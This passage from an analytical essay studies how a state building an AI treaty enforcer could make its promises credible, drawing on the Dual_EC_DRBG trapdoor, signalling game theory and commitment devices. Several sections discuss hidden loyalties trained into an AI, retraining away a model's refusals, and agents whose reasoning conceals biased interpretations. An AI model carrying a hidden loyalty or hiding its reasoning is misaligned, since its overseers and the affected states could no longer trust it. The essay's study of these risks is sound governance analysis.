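This history might encourage a builder deciding whether to rig an enforcer. The mathematics showing that a trapdoor was possible was public within fourteen months of the standard, but it didn't prove that one existed, and the algorithm stayed in dozens of commercial products. Serious consequences came only after seven years and a leak. At δ = 0.9, a seven-year delay reduces the value of the endless punishment from 45 to about 21.5. A builder certain of being caught seven years later would therefore be slightly less deterred than one with a 50% chance of being caught at once.

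The NSA did face consequences, though. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then its research director, called the agency's continued support for the algorithm "regrettable" and admitted that it cast suspicion on the NSA's other work on standards, as Threatpost's *NSA Official* reported. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* describes how reviewers of NIST's standards went on to question other curves that the NSA had chosen without explanation. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest recommended replacing a digital signature standard for this reason. The NSA could suffer these consequences because its customers were free to switch to another algorithm, which outsiders living under a rigged enforcer could not do.

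NIST was in a similar position to an honest president with a dishonest security agency. NIST's staff published and defended the standard, but another part of the same government had chosen the constants and would not explain them.

An outsider can also take over a trapdoor. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value for the constant Q. In 2012 an unknown intruder changed that constant in Juniper's source code, which let anyone who knew the matching secret number read some of the traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper disclosed the change only in December 2015. A's override key could be stolen in much the same way, which gives even a selfish builder some reason not to keep one.

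### An open competition and a public rule

NIST had handled an earlier standard differently. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for the ageing American encryption standard. It accepted fifteen candidates and cut them to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The rival teams had an incentive to look for faults in each other's designs, and they did so in public. When NIST dropped Dual_EC_DRBG, it still allowed random-number generators built on AES, among other ciphers.

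Cryptographers have also learned to distrust unexplained constants, so they often generate constants by a simple public rule. SHA-256, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, takes one set of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. This rule leaves the designer little room to hide anything in the constants. The NSA designed SHA-256 too, so it was able to follow this practice.

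How well a public rule prevents cheating depends on how strict the public is about which rules it accepts. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) found that how hard it is to sabotage a standard curve depends on what the public will accept. Suppose one constant in a thousand has a weakness that only the saboteur knows about, and 10,000 rules would all look natural. The saboteur can try them all and expect ten to produce a weak constant.

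State A could borrow both practices for the text of its specification. Anybody could propose rules, rivals could attack the drafts, and A would have to justify each number, such as the age at which the right to leave begins. A would then find it much harder to slip favourable rules past C. The practices would do far less to guard against a hidden loyalty in the trained machine. A cipher is short enough for a single expert to study every step, but nobody can read a trained machine that way. An open contest over the text also wouldn't settle who does the training.

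### Reasons a builder might stay honest

The test makes cheating look almost inevitable once s reaches zero, but it does not show how large V_D is. If A's leaders would gain nothing from a rigged enforcer, or would be ashamed of one, they will stay honest without any threat of punishment.

Abundance might make V_D small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could bring enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. A country that rich has little to gain by taking more from C. With a V_D of 20, the builder in the example would stay honest even at a 50% chance of detection. But wealth doesn't settle disputes over religion or territory, and it can't put two countries in first place. A might also rig the enforcer out of fear, to protect itself from whatever B does next. With s at zero, abundance would have to remove the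 gain entirely to keep A honest, and these motives make that unlikely.

Legitimacy is a better candidate, because leaders do sometimes give up power they could have kept. Davidson and colleagues cite George Washington, who declined to seek a third term as president, as did most of his successors. That custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and the country then wrote the limit into its constitution. So self-restraint can last a long time, but an enforcer may run for thousands of years, and every government able to alter it would have to show the same restraint. Concern for reputation also deters only visible cheating, so a leader who wanted both the advantage and a good name would give the AI a hidden loyalty rather than write an unfair rule.

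People inside A might also object. Officials have refused orders, soldiers have declined to join coups, and a leak finally discredited Dual_EC_DRBG. Suppose fifty people must know about the rigging and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it before the enforcer starts work. The chance that at least one does is 92%, well above the two thirds needed to deter the builder in the original example. If AI did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would be 23%. Automation could therefore remove this safeguard at about the time A became able to build an enforcer. Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI systems used in research should themselves refuse to insert secret loyalties. This would restore some of the safeguard, unless the people in charge had trained the refusal away.

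The last reason is that nobody knows yet who will build the enforcer. Suppose a country would gain 30 by rigging it but lose 90 if a rival did. If its chance of being the builder is p, it does better under a general ban on rigging whenever 30p is less than 90(1 − p), or p is below 75%. In a close race every contender is below that figure, so all of them should want the ban. Davidson and his co-authors similarly argue that, in the case of coups, leaders who do not know who will end up with the power have good reason to support strong protections.

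This is the most promising of the four, but it has a time limit. As A pulls ahead, p rises past 75%, and A begins to regret the ban just when A's promise starts to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive. Signing early helps only if the agreement still binds the winner afterwards. While the race is open, a country that plans to cheat loses nothing by signing alongside the honest ones, so state B learns very little from A's signature.

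## What costly signals can and cannot prove

A costly signal is an action that a state that planned to cheat would not find worth copying, so State B would learn more from one than from A's signature. Economists worked out when such signals succeed, and political scientists have since applied their findings to threats and promises between states.

### Separating and pooling

The economist Michael Spence explained costly signals in 1973 with an example about job applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and employers would pay an able worker 100 and a less able one 60 but cannot tell them apart. A degree teaches nothing useful, and getting one takes effort equivalent to 25 in pay for an able worker and 50 for a less able one. A degree raises pay by 40, so only able workers study, and employers can safely treat every graduate as able. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium,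 because each type does best by acting differently and so reveals its ability. If the effort is equivalent to only 5 for an able worker and 10 for a less able one, the result is a pooling equilibrium, in which everybody studies, employers pay every graduate the average of 80, and they learn nothing from a degree.

### Four kinds of cost

James Fearon brought the idea into the study of war in 1997. He described how a leader can back up a threat by sinking costs, which means spending up front on something like moving troops, or by tying hands, which means arranging to be penalized later for backing down. Public promises tie hands because voters may punish a leader who breaks one. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

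Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the leader pays and in whether the leader's later conduct affects the cost. That leaves two combinations that political scientists had not studied separately. Quek calls them instalment costs and reducible costs. A country that builds a nuclear base abroad takes on an instalment cost, because it must keep paying for the base whatever happens. A country that builds bomb shelters takes on a reducible cost, because it pays now but recovers some of the cost if it goes to war, when the shelters save lives. The table shows what each kind might look like for state A as it builds the enforcer.

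| Kind of cost | When A pays | Does A's later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A pays for a large programme of safety research |
| Instalment | Later | No | A pays every year to house foreign observers |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks its promise | A's president makes a public pledge |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, A recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A hands over a deposit |

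Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. The signal had cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, people found the threat more credible than a free one only when the cost was 10. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2.

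Politicians respond to costly signals too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament in which both of Fearon's signals affected how determined the members thought a leader was. The historical evidence for tying hands is weaker. Quek cites a 2012 study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that leaders' fear of the consequences of breaking a promise was crucial in any of them.

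### The restraint game

All of this evidence concerns threats, whereas state B wants to know whether to believe a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest rewrote Fearon's game for that purpose. Their version has four steps:

1. Chance makes state A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, and state B knows only the odds.
2. A chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero.
3. State B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. A war costs each side c and ends the game.
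4. If B has waited, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs B an amount V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from it, and a restrained A gains nothing.

If A doesn't use its advantage, both sides get a payoff of zero, minus the cost of the signal for A. With an enforcer, A would exploit its advantage by switching on a rigged version, so V_D and V_B mean the same as before. In the example below, war lowers each side's payoff by 10, and V_D is 100.

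Suppose state B will attack unless state A sends a signal that carries a sunk cost. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 10, since that is what it would lose in the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 110, because persuading B to wait lets it avoid the loss of 10 and gain 100. The aggressive A would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained A would, so no sunk cost, however large, can separate the two types. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A will owe them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

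Sunk costs are better evidence of sincerity for threats than for promises of restraint. When a country threatens war over a province, the country that cares most about the province gains most if its rival gives way, so it will give up more than a bluffer would to be believed. When a country promises restraint, a liar gains most from being believed, so it may give up more than a sincere country would. Quek's participants found a large sunk cost convincing, and with a threat they may have been right. State B's leaders could make a serious mistake if they judged A's promises the same way.

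If state B learns nothing from A's spending, it must rely on its initial estimate of the chance that A is aggressive. Suppose B would lose 200 if A exploited it. Waiting then makes sense only if B's estimate is at most 10/200, or 5%. This is the acceptance condition from earlier, with war as the alternative and no gain to B from peace.

### When a broken promise is expensive

Tying hands works better because A loses m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A then gets 100 − m from exploiting and zero from holding back, so it holds back if m is at least 100. In general, both types hold back if m ≥ V_D. Both also send the signal, since they lose nothing by sending it if they keep their word. State B never finds out which type it faces, but it is safe either way. If m were only 60, the aggressive A would send the signal, wait for its advantage, then exploit it and gain 40.

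Reducible costs give the same threshold. A pays 100 in advance and gets it back only if it does not exploit, so an aggressive A again has nothing to gain from exploitation. Patell and Guest prefer reducible costs in one respect, because a deposit does not depend on anyone being angry enough to punish A.

It takes more to make the two types act differently. In the game as described, an aggressive A always prefers to send the signal, since the worst that can happen afterwards is that it holds back and scores zero, which is better than a war. Patell and Guest therefore add a cost, r, that an aggressive A suffers if it leaves its advantage unused. Such a state might be terrified that B will build its own powerful AI and erase the lead. A separating equilibrium now exists if two conditions hold:

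m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c

Exploiting after the signal and holding back must each be at least as bad for the aggressive A as fighting now. With r = 15, the condition on holding back is met, and the condition on exploiting requires m to be at least 110. The table shows what an aggressive A would do at three sizes of signal.

| Penalty m | Send no signal and fight | Signal, then exploit | Signal, then hold back | What the aggressive A does |
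|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | −10 | −5 | −15 | Signals, then exploits |
| 112 | −10 | −12 | −15 | Sends no signal and fights |
| 120 | −10 | −20 | −15 | Sends no signal and fights |

A restrained A signals in every row and scores zero, so at 112 and 120 state B can tell a restrained A from an aggressive one. But this knowledge leads B into a war with the aggressive A. B would be better off in the earlier case, where an aggressive A passes as restrained and acts with restraint.

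In the first row, fear also makes A harder to restrain. Without it, a penalty of 105 would be enough. With r = 5, an aggressive A holds back only if m is at least 105, since it now weighs a gain of 100 − m against a loss of 5. With r = 15, no penalty prevents war with an aggressive A, because it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty or live with an unused advantage. If B wants A to show restraint, it therefore has some reason to calm A's fears about B's own AI programme.

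### Where a large enough penalty would come from

Most penalties for breaking a promise are small compared with V_D. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, though they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the damage to a country's reputation from breaking its assurances can make them credible. But reputation matters mostly to a country that still needs others, and the enforcer could remove that need, as the repeated-game test showed.

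Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because a country that could have been admired for its inventions might not enjoy ruling the world as a tyrant. They judge this deterrent too weak to make a promise credible by itself, and an aggressive A by definition cares less about it.

The penalty also has to be large when A faces the temptation, which may be years after it sends the signal. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose A arranges to forfeit a sum of money equivalent to a penalty of 100 in the game. If powerful AI then makes A's economy ten times larger, losing the same sum might hurt only a tenth as much, and an aggressive A would come out 90 ahead. Patell and Guest suggest letting the sum grow with the economy, or staking something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

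A's good behaviour today is open to the same doubt. A may respect its neighbours because it wants to, or because they can still hurt it. State B has only seen how A acts while they can hurt it.

### When the leaders change

Patell and Guest's other worry is type shift. The game assumes that A stays restrained or aggressive throughout, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds, perhaps because great power has come within reach. To model this, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before the last step, with probability p. State B then expects to lose pV_B by waiting and c by fighting, so it waits only if:

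p ≤ c/V_B

With the earlier numbers, the limit is again 5%. If state A holds three elections before the enforcer is ready, and each carries a 3% chance of bringing in an aggressive government, the total risk is about 9%, which is above the limit, so state B attacks.

Patell and Guest say that type shift can break the tying-hands equilibrium in this way, but their own payoffs do not support this claim. That equilibrium exists only when m ≥ V_D, and a penalty that large also restrains an aggressive A. If a restrained A turned aggressive, the penalty would still hold it back. State B would therefore lose nothing by waiting, even if it were certain that A's government would change for the worse.

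If the penalty m already restrains an aggressive A, a change of type matters only when the new leaders' gain exceeds m. Suppose m is 100 and a new president values domination at 150. That president would still be 50 better off after the penalty. The p in the condition should therefore be the chance of leaders whose gain exceeds m, which may be much smaller than the chance of aggressive leaders. A also has a reason to set m well above what its rivals now think its present leaders could gain.

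The condition does apply in full to sunk and instalment costs, since they restrain nobody at the last step. It also applies to some separating signals. In the table, a penalty of 112 makes an aggressive A fight at the start. But if a restrained A sends that signal and turns aggressive after B has waited, it will exploit, because −12 is better than −15. The penalty would have to be at least 115 to stop it. So a signal can prove that A is restrained when A sends it and still not protect B against A's next government.

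### Kydd's case for smaller gestures

The political scientist Andrew Kydd was much more hopeful. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. In his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he concluded that such states can always find suitable signals, however little they trust each other at first. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes his game and reports a laboratory test of it.

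In each of two rounds, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A state that cooperates while the other defects scores −1, and if both defect, each scores 0. A benign state scores 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator. A hostile state scores 1 and 2 respectively, so it always prefers to exploit. A multiplier, α, makes the first round count for less or more than the second. With an α of 0.2, for instance, first-round scores count a fifth as much as second-round scores.

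Let t be the probability each state assigns to the other being benign. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up α, whichever type it meets, for a chance t of fooling a benign partner and collecting 2 in the second round. It will therefore defect in the first round if α is at least 2t. A benign state takes a risk by cooperating early, but it loses less on average because it prefers mutual cooperation. When t is below one half, it will take the risk if α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). If α lies between those two limits, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so they can trust each other in the second.

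If each state sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the first round can be worth anywhere from two thirds as much as the second to twice as much. At 10% trust, it must be worth between 20% and 25% as much. Such a range always exists, as Kydd claimed, but it narrows quickly as trust falls. At 1% trust it runs from 2% to about 2.04%, and no diplomat could measure the stakes of a negotiation that precisely.

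Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, without asking the West to make similar cuts first. A Soviet leader who hoped to attack Western Europe would have given up much more by withdrawing those tanks than one who mainly wanted security, because Soviet nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. On Kydd's account, steps like these eventually persuaded even very suspicious Westerners that Soviet aims had changed.

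The cuts were probably not the only cause. Gorbachev had already signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles, begun withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, released dissidents and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so even a hostile leader had a reason to save money on tanks. Kydd used his historical chapters to illustrate the theory and did not claim that they tested it.

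Yoder and Haynes's test was more controlled. They paired 321 people, mostly undergraduates, for repeated plays of the game, assigned each a type, and paid them according to their scores. Of all cooperative signals, fewer than 60% came from benign players when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% did when it was worth twice as much. Players also trusted these signals more when the first round was worth more. Benign pairs cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted.

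The players still cooperated far less than they should have. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that signals reduce mistrust but do not remove it. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like governments, but there is little reason to expect governments facing the loss of their independence to be more trusting.

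### Why the two models disagree

Kydd's conclusion depends on the assumption that benign and hostile states run the same risk of being cheated when they pass up a chance to exploit, but only the hostile state gives up the gains from exploiting. In Patell and Guest's model of sunk costs, the signal m costs both types the same. If it cost only the aggressive type anything, an aggressive A would still pay up to 110 to keep state B waiting, but a restrained A could send, at no cost to itself, a signal that would cost an aggressive A 110, so B could tell them apart.

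This change makes trust possible again, but A may not be able to earn it. A would have to pass up something now that an aggressive A would value at 110, which is more than the whole prize at the end. A country that has not yet gained its decisive advantage will have few opportunities that large, and an aggressive A can pass up the smaller ones and wait for the prize.

Gorbachev's cuts also made later aggression harder, since a hostile successor would have had to rebuild the divisions and move them back in full view. State A, however, could scrap every tank it owns without weakening its future enforcer. To make a comparable sacrifice, it would have to give up some of whatever gives it its lead, such as its best computer chips. Yoder and Haynes point to newer models, some of them their own, in which states can still reassure rivals while power is shifting between them. But an enforcer would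 be an unusually hard case for those models because the shift might never reverse.

### Signals an enforcer's builder could send

The easiest thing A can do is talk. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy provides some evidence, because state B can watch whether A's officials keep emphasising the same goals, and fresh reassurances after each change of government help B judge the risk of type shift. But an aggressive A could also hire diplomats who stay consistent.

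A could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of the AI systems it already uses. Patell and Guest regard this as a signal even if A could easily get round the text, and as a stronger one if A must follow a public procedure to change it. Spending heavily on making AI systems obey their specifications would be less persuasive, because A wants obedient systems whatever it intends to do with them. State B should therefore count only what A spends beyond what it would have spent anyway.

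Appointing officials with a long record of restraint sends a signal that lasts only while they are in office. Laws last longer. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require its president to consult Congress before any first strike, which would make a broken promise more public and so more costly. The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons that involved no soldiers and ended within an afternoon. A law about the enforcer would need to cover an override key that one official can turn in a second.

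Some of these signals could frighten state B. If A announces strict new rules for secret weapons derived from AI, B may conclude that A has such weapons or soon will. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

By Kydd's reasoning, A could send a different kind of signal by giving up something that only a bully would want. A could hand back a disputed province before the enforcer freezes the border. It could also start following its own two rules now, and let any region or religious community inside A leave if its members wish. A government that wanted to dominate others would probably mind these steps much more than one that believed in the rules.

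C gives A another chance of this kind. C cannot start a war, so A has no reason to send it a signal in the restraint game. But A already has overwhelming power over C, and state B can observe how A uses it. This is useful evidence about the power shift problem because it shows how A treats someone who cannot hit back. It is imperfect, though, since a patient, aggressive A might spare C for a few years to deceive B.

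### How much doubt helps

The restraint game makes A's position look worse than it may be today, because state B is certain in the game that A will gain a decisive advantage. As Patell and Guest argue, real rivals have doubts about this, which make reassurance easier. In the example, if B was sure of A's coming advantage, it could tolerate only a 5% chance that A was aggressive. If B saw just a one-in-four chance that A would ever gain the advantage, it could tolerate 20%. Appointments, laws and diplomacy might lower B's estimate of the chance that A is aggressive from 30% to 20%, but probably not to 5%. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's restraint needs to last only until they do.

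Doubt helps by making state B more patient. It does not reduce the penalty needed to restrain an aggressive A, because A faces that penalty only once it has the advantage, when the prize is worth the full 100.

Once A asks B to accept a finished enforcer, B can hardly keep doubting that such a machine is possible or that A is about to have one. B's tolerance would fall from 20% back to 5% just as A needed its consent, and B would also lose hope of catching up if the enforcer prevented it. Modest signals can therefore keep the peace while A is still developing the enforcer, but A would need stronger ones to get B to accept it. Patell and Guest think that making restraint credible to a rival certain of the coming advantage might take both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs, including devices that make breaking a promise impossible or ruinous.

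## Ways for the builder to bind itself

State A could bind itself with any of six devices, each of which makes it give something up in advance. Some penalize A for breaking its promise, and others prevent it from doing so.

| Device | What A gives up | What acts if A cheats | Easiest escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips deposited abroad | Physical control of part of its computing power | The host country | Seize the chips first |
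| Automatic degradation | Certainty that its own data centres and weapons will work | Sensors that detect an attack | Fool the sensors or build spares |
| Defence-only weapons | The power to strike first with them | The weapon, by not firing | Fake an attack on itself |
| Limits in chips | The power to train or run some kinds of AI | The chip, by not running | Use other chips |
| Written specification | The full obedience of its own AI | The AI, by refusing | Retrain it |
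| Shared control | The sole say over the machine | Partner governments | Win them over or shut them out |

Most of these have not been built. Patell and Guest, who describe several of them, think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic ones today, and they doubt that it should.

### Chips in another country

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable until its owner has kept a promise. If State A gets its deposit back on a fixed date, or when its AI reaches some milestone, A can wait, collect the deposit and attack the next day. A could instead agree to leave the deposit in place for some years after the milestone. State B would then have time to negotiate or catch up while A was unlikely to attack.

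Patell and Guest's better idea is for A to deposit something it can use without getting it back. A could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over, and run them remotely to train and operate its systems. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

The power shift problem is also less serious for chips than for money, because computing power probably matters more as AI improves. But chips go out of date within years, so A must keep sending new ones, and it could let the deposit shrink without openly breaking the agreement. B should therefore watch the share of A's chips that is abroad. If A starts with two million chips at home and two million abroad, then adds four million at home, the deposit is the same size but has fallen from half of A's computing power to a quarter.

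A and B would find it hard to agree on a host. The host must act within minutes, and A must not be able to intimidate it or buy it off. A host that may keep the chips it seizes has a motive to invent a violation, so A would be safer with one that can only destroy them. B would be the most vigilant host, but A would be very unlikely to put its best computers within reach of its main rival.

An escrow also works best when the breach is a single event, such as an invasion, that gives the host a clear reason to act. A rigged enforcer might instead favour A in one close ruling out of ten, and a host is unlikely to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over one more such ruling.

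### Penalties that trigger themselves

A could remove the host and let a machine impose the penalty. Given credible evidence that A had struck first, the machine would lock or destroy some of A's own key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation, and their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to A's military data centres. They say a crude, manual version may already exist, because the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which American agencies link to China, has broken into American infrastructure.

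The closest precedent is the "snapback" of sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could report that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only block the vote to continue the relief, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran.

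The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them as valid. The sanctions were automatic in law, but governments still had to stop the shipments and freeze the accounts, and Iran's most important partners would not. Iran was also much weaker than the states that punished it, whereas A would be the strongest state in the world.

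A switch wired into A's power supply would need no cooperation from other governments, but it could go off by mistake. If the penalty meant a loss of 200 for A and the risk of a false alarm were 2% a year, an honest A would expect to lose 4 a year for as long as the switch existed. B, or anyone else who wanted to cripple A, would also have a reason to forge the evidence that triggers it. Patell and Guest are unsure whether to include a way of halting the penalty, like the Security Council's vote. A very powerful A might be able to force a halt, but if the penalty couldn't be halted, a mistake could be disastrous, and A would insist on such strict proof that the switch might never go off.

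### Weapons that can only defend

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Patell and Guest apply the idea to AI-derived weapons. If a weapon can fire only in response to aggression, A cannot use it to strike first, and nobody has to punish A for trying. American nuclear weapons already have a related safeguard, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these restrain a rogue officer and not the country that holds the codes.

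B would have to believe that A had not tampered with the constraints and was not building replacements without them. The shields would also have to make up a large share of A's arsenal, or A could attack with the rest. And they would have to be hard to fool, since A might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, while B might hide a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest add that agreeing on the conditions would be difficult, because each side has an incentive to argue for conditions it privately knows how to fake.

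Narrower constraints are easier to agree on. A missile that disables itself on entering B's airspace only has to determine its location, not who started the war.

An enforcer that stayed out of everyone's territory could still enforce a ban on attack fairly well, by shooting down whatever crossed a border. It would be no use for enforcing the other rule, free exit, because protecting someone who wants to leave C means acting inside C.

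Defensive weapons can also be threatening. If A had a shield that stopped every missile, it could attack with its ordinary forces without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. So B would want a shield that protected B as well as A, or a cap on A's other weapons.

### Limits built into chips

A could also build limits into the computers its AI needs. Engineers have proposed chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which would let their makers restrict what anybody can train or run on them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need several more years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes the needs of a national regulator, which has authority over the companies it inspects, from those of a treaty body, which must verify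 the conduct of states. It cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Useful abilities and dangerous ones are hard to separate. An AI barred from designing weapons may still do chemistry or engineering that someone else uses to make them. But banning research that might have military uses would remove much of A's reason to build powerful AI.

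A could also use chips that lack the limits, which becomes easier as AI training becomes more efficient. Suppose A promises not to train any system with more than 10²⁷ operations outside inspected facilities, and its chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of that size would occupy about 116,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. If better methods later achieved the same result with 10²⁵ operations, A would need only about 1,160 chips, which would fit in one modest building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". It argues that a control regime must cover every place with enough capacity to break the agreement, and the number of such places grows as the computing power needed falls.

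### An AI that refuses its own maker

Besides using hardware to limit what an AI can do, a builder can write a specification that tells it what to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would check each task against a treaty before accepting it. An agent would look for provisions the task might breach and consider their plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of an arbitration body set up by the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that exceeded a limit the parties had agreed on.

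Building the constraint into the agent itself might require less intrusive inspection than other agreements, because nobody has to watch everything the agent does. It could also make a promise to share the wealth from AI almost irrevocable.

State B would worry most about how A's agents interpret the rules. Developers commonly train models on human approval, which tends to make them agree with their users, so A's agents might settle on strained readings that suit A. An agent's written reasoning might not reveal this. *Treaty-Following AI* reports experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but, when pressed, turned out to have relied on inappropriate sources such as reports by non-profit organisations.

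Both sides could judge the agents by their conclusions, as people largely do with human judges, and test them on hard cases until they agreed that the rulings were acceptable. That might satisfy B on the cases it thought to try, but A could still deploy an agent with a different text or a hidden instruction. Patell and Guest also point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

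Developers already write documents of this kind for commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that an AI that refuses could be a check, as soldiers and officials once were. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement that came with the document, also describes "hard constraints", things Claude should never do whatever its instructions.

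OpenAI made a related pledge in the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, its guidelines for model behavior. It said it would not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. This is a promise about what OpenAI will permit, so a rival would still have to trust the company to keep it.

Anthropic's instruction is closer to what B wants, but the constitution also gives a very high priority to not undermining the company's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down its models. There are good safety reasons for this, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI's values are right the first time. But it means Claude's refusal lasts only until somebody retrains Claude. If A's enforcer worked the same way, a minister who could give it orders but not retrain it could not override its refusal, so a rigging plot would have to include the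 engineers. The refusal would only delay A's government as a whole, which controls the engineers.

The company can also rewrite the text. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution as its understanding improves, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it names nobody who must approve a change. He agrees that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. He would like Anthropic to commit to consulting at least one named author and the latest version of Claude about every change, and to announcing publicly any decision to override them. He also thinks the document is harder to withdraw than it looks. Public discussion of it will end up in the training data of later models, which will then be able to detect that something changed.

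Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, but the company also has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. The equivalent for A would be to run a fair enforcer in public while keeping a separate military system that the same rules do not fully cover.

Publishing the text lets outsiders object to it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* introduces an article in which Shany, a legal scholar, credits Anthropic with openness even about awkward matters, such as its own interests generally taking precedence over those of users. If A's draft contained a clause like that, C could refuse to sign.

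### A pledge that its maker revised

Anthropic's safety policy shows that a company may not keep a voluntary promise under competitive pressure. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

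The company had a serious argument and made the change openly, but the case is still discouraging for state B. The same company wrote the pledge, judged whether the conditions for a pause had arrived, and decided that the pledge no longer made sense. No outsider could trigger a penalty, and the company needed no one else's consent to drop the pledge. A government that had promised not to rig its enforcer could find an equally serious argument, probably about B, for dropping that promise.

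B might like the revised version because a promise to pause only when ahead is easier to keep than a promise to pause regardless, so people have more reason to believe it. The promise also applies when B most needs protection, since B fears a leader far more than one competitor among several. But the company still decides whether its lead is significant, and an outsider would want somebody else to judge that.

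### Nine governments and one machine

A could give others a share of the machine so that no government could revise the terms alone. The philosopher William MacAskill worked out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The AGI in his plan is not an enforcer, but the same arrangement could apply to one.

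The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders a combined 15%. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies could not vote.

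Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the choice of developer, the release of a model, and the AI's alignment targets, meaning the basic content of its specification. MacAskill's example of such a target is a constraint that would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

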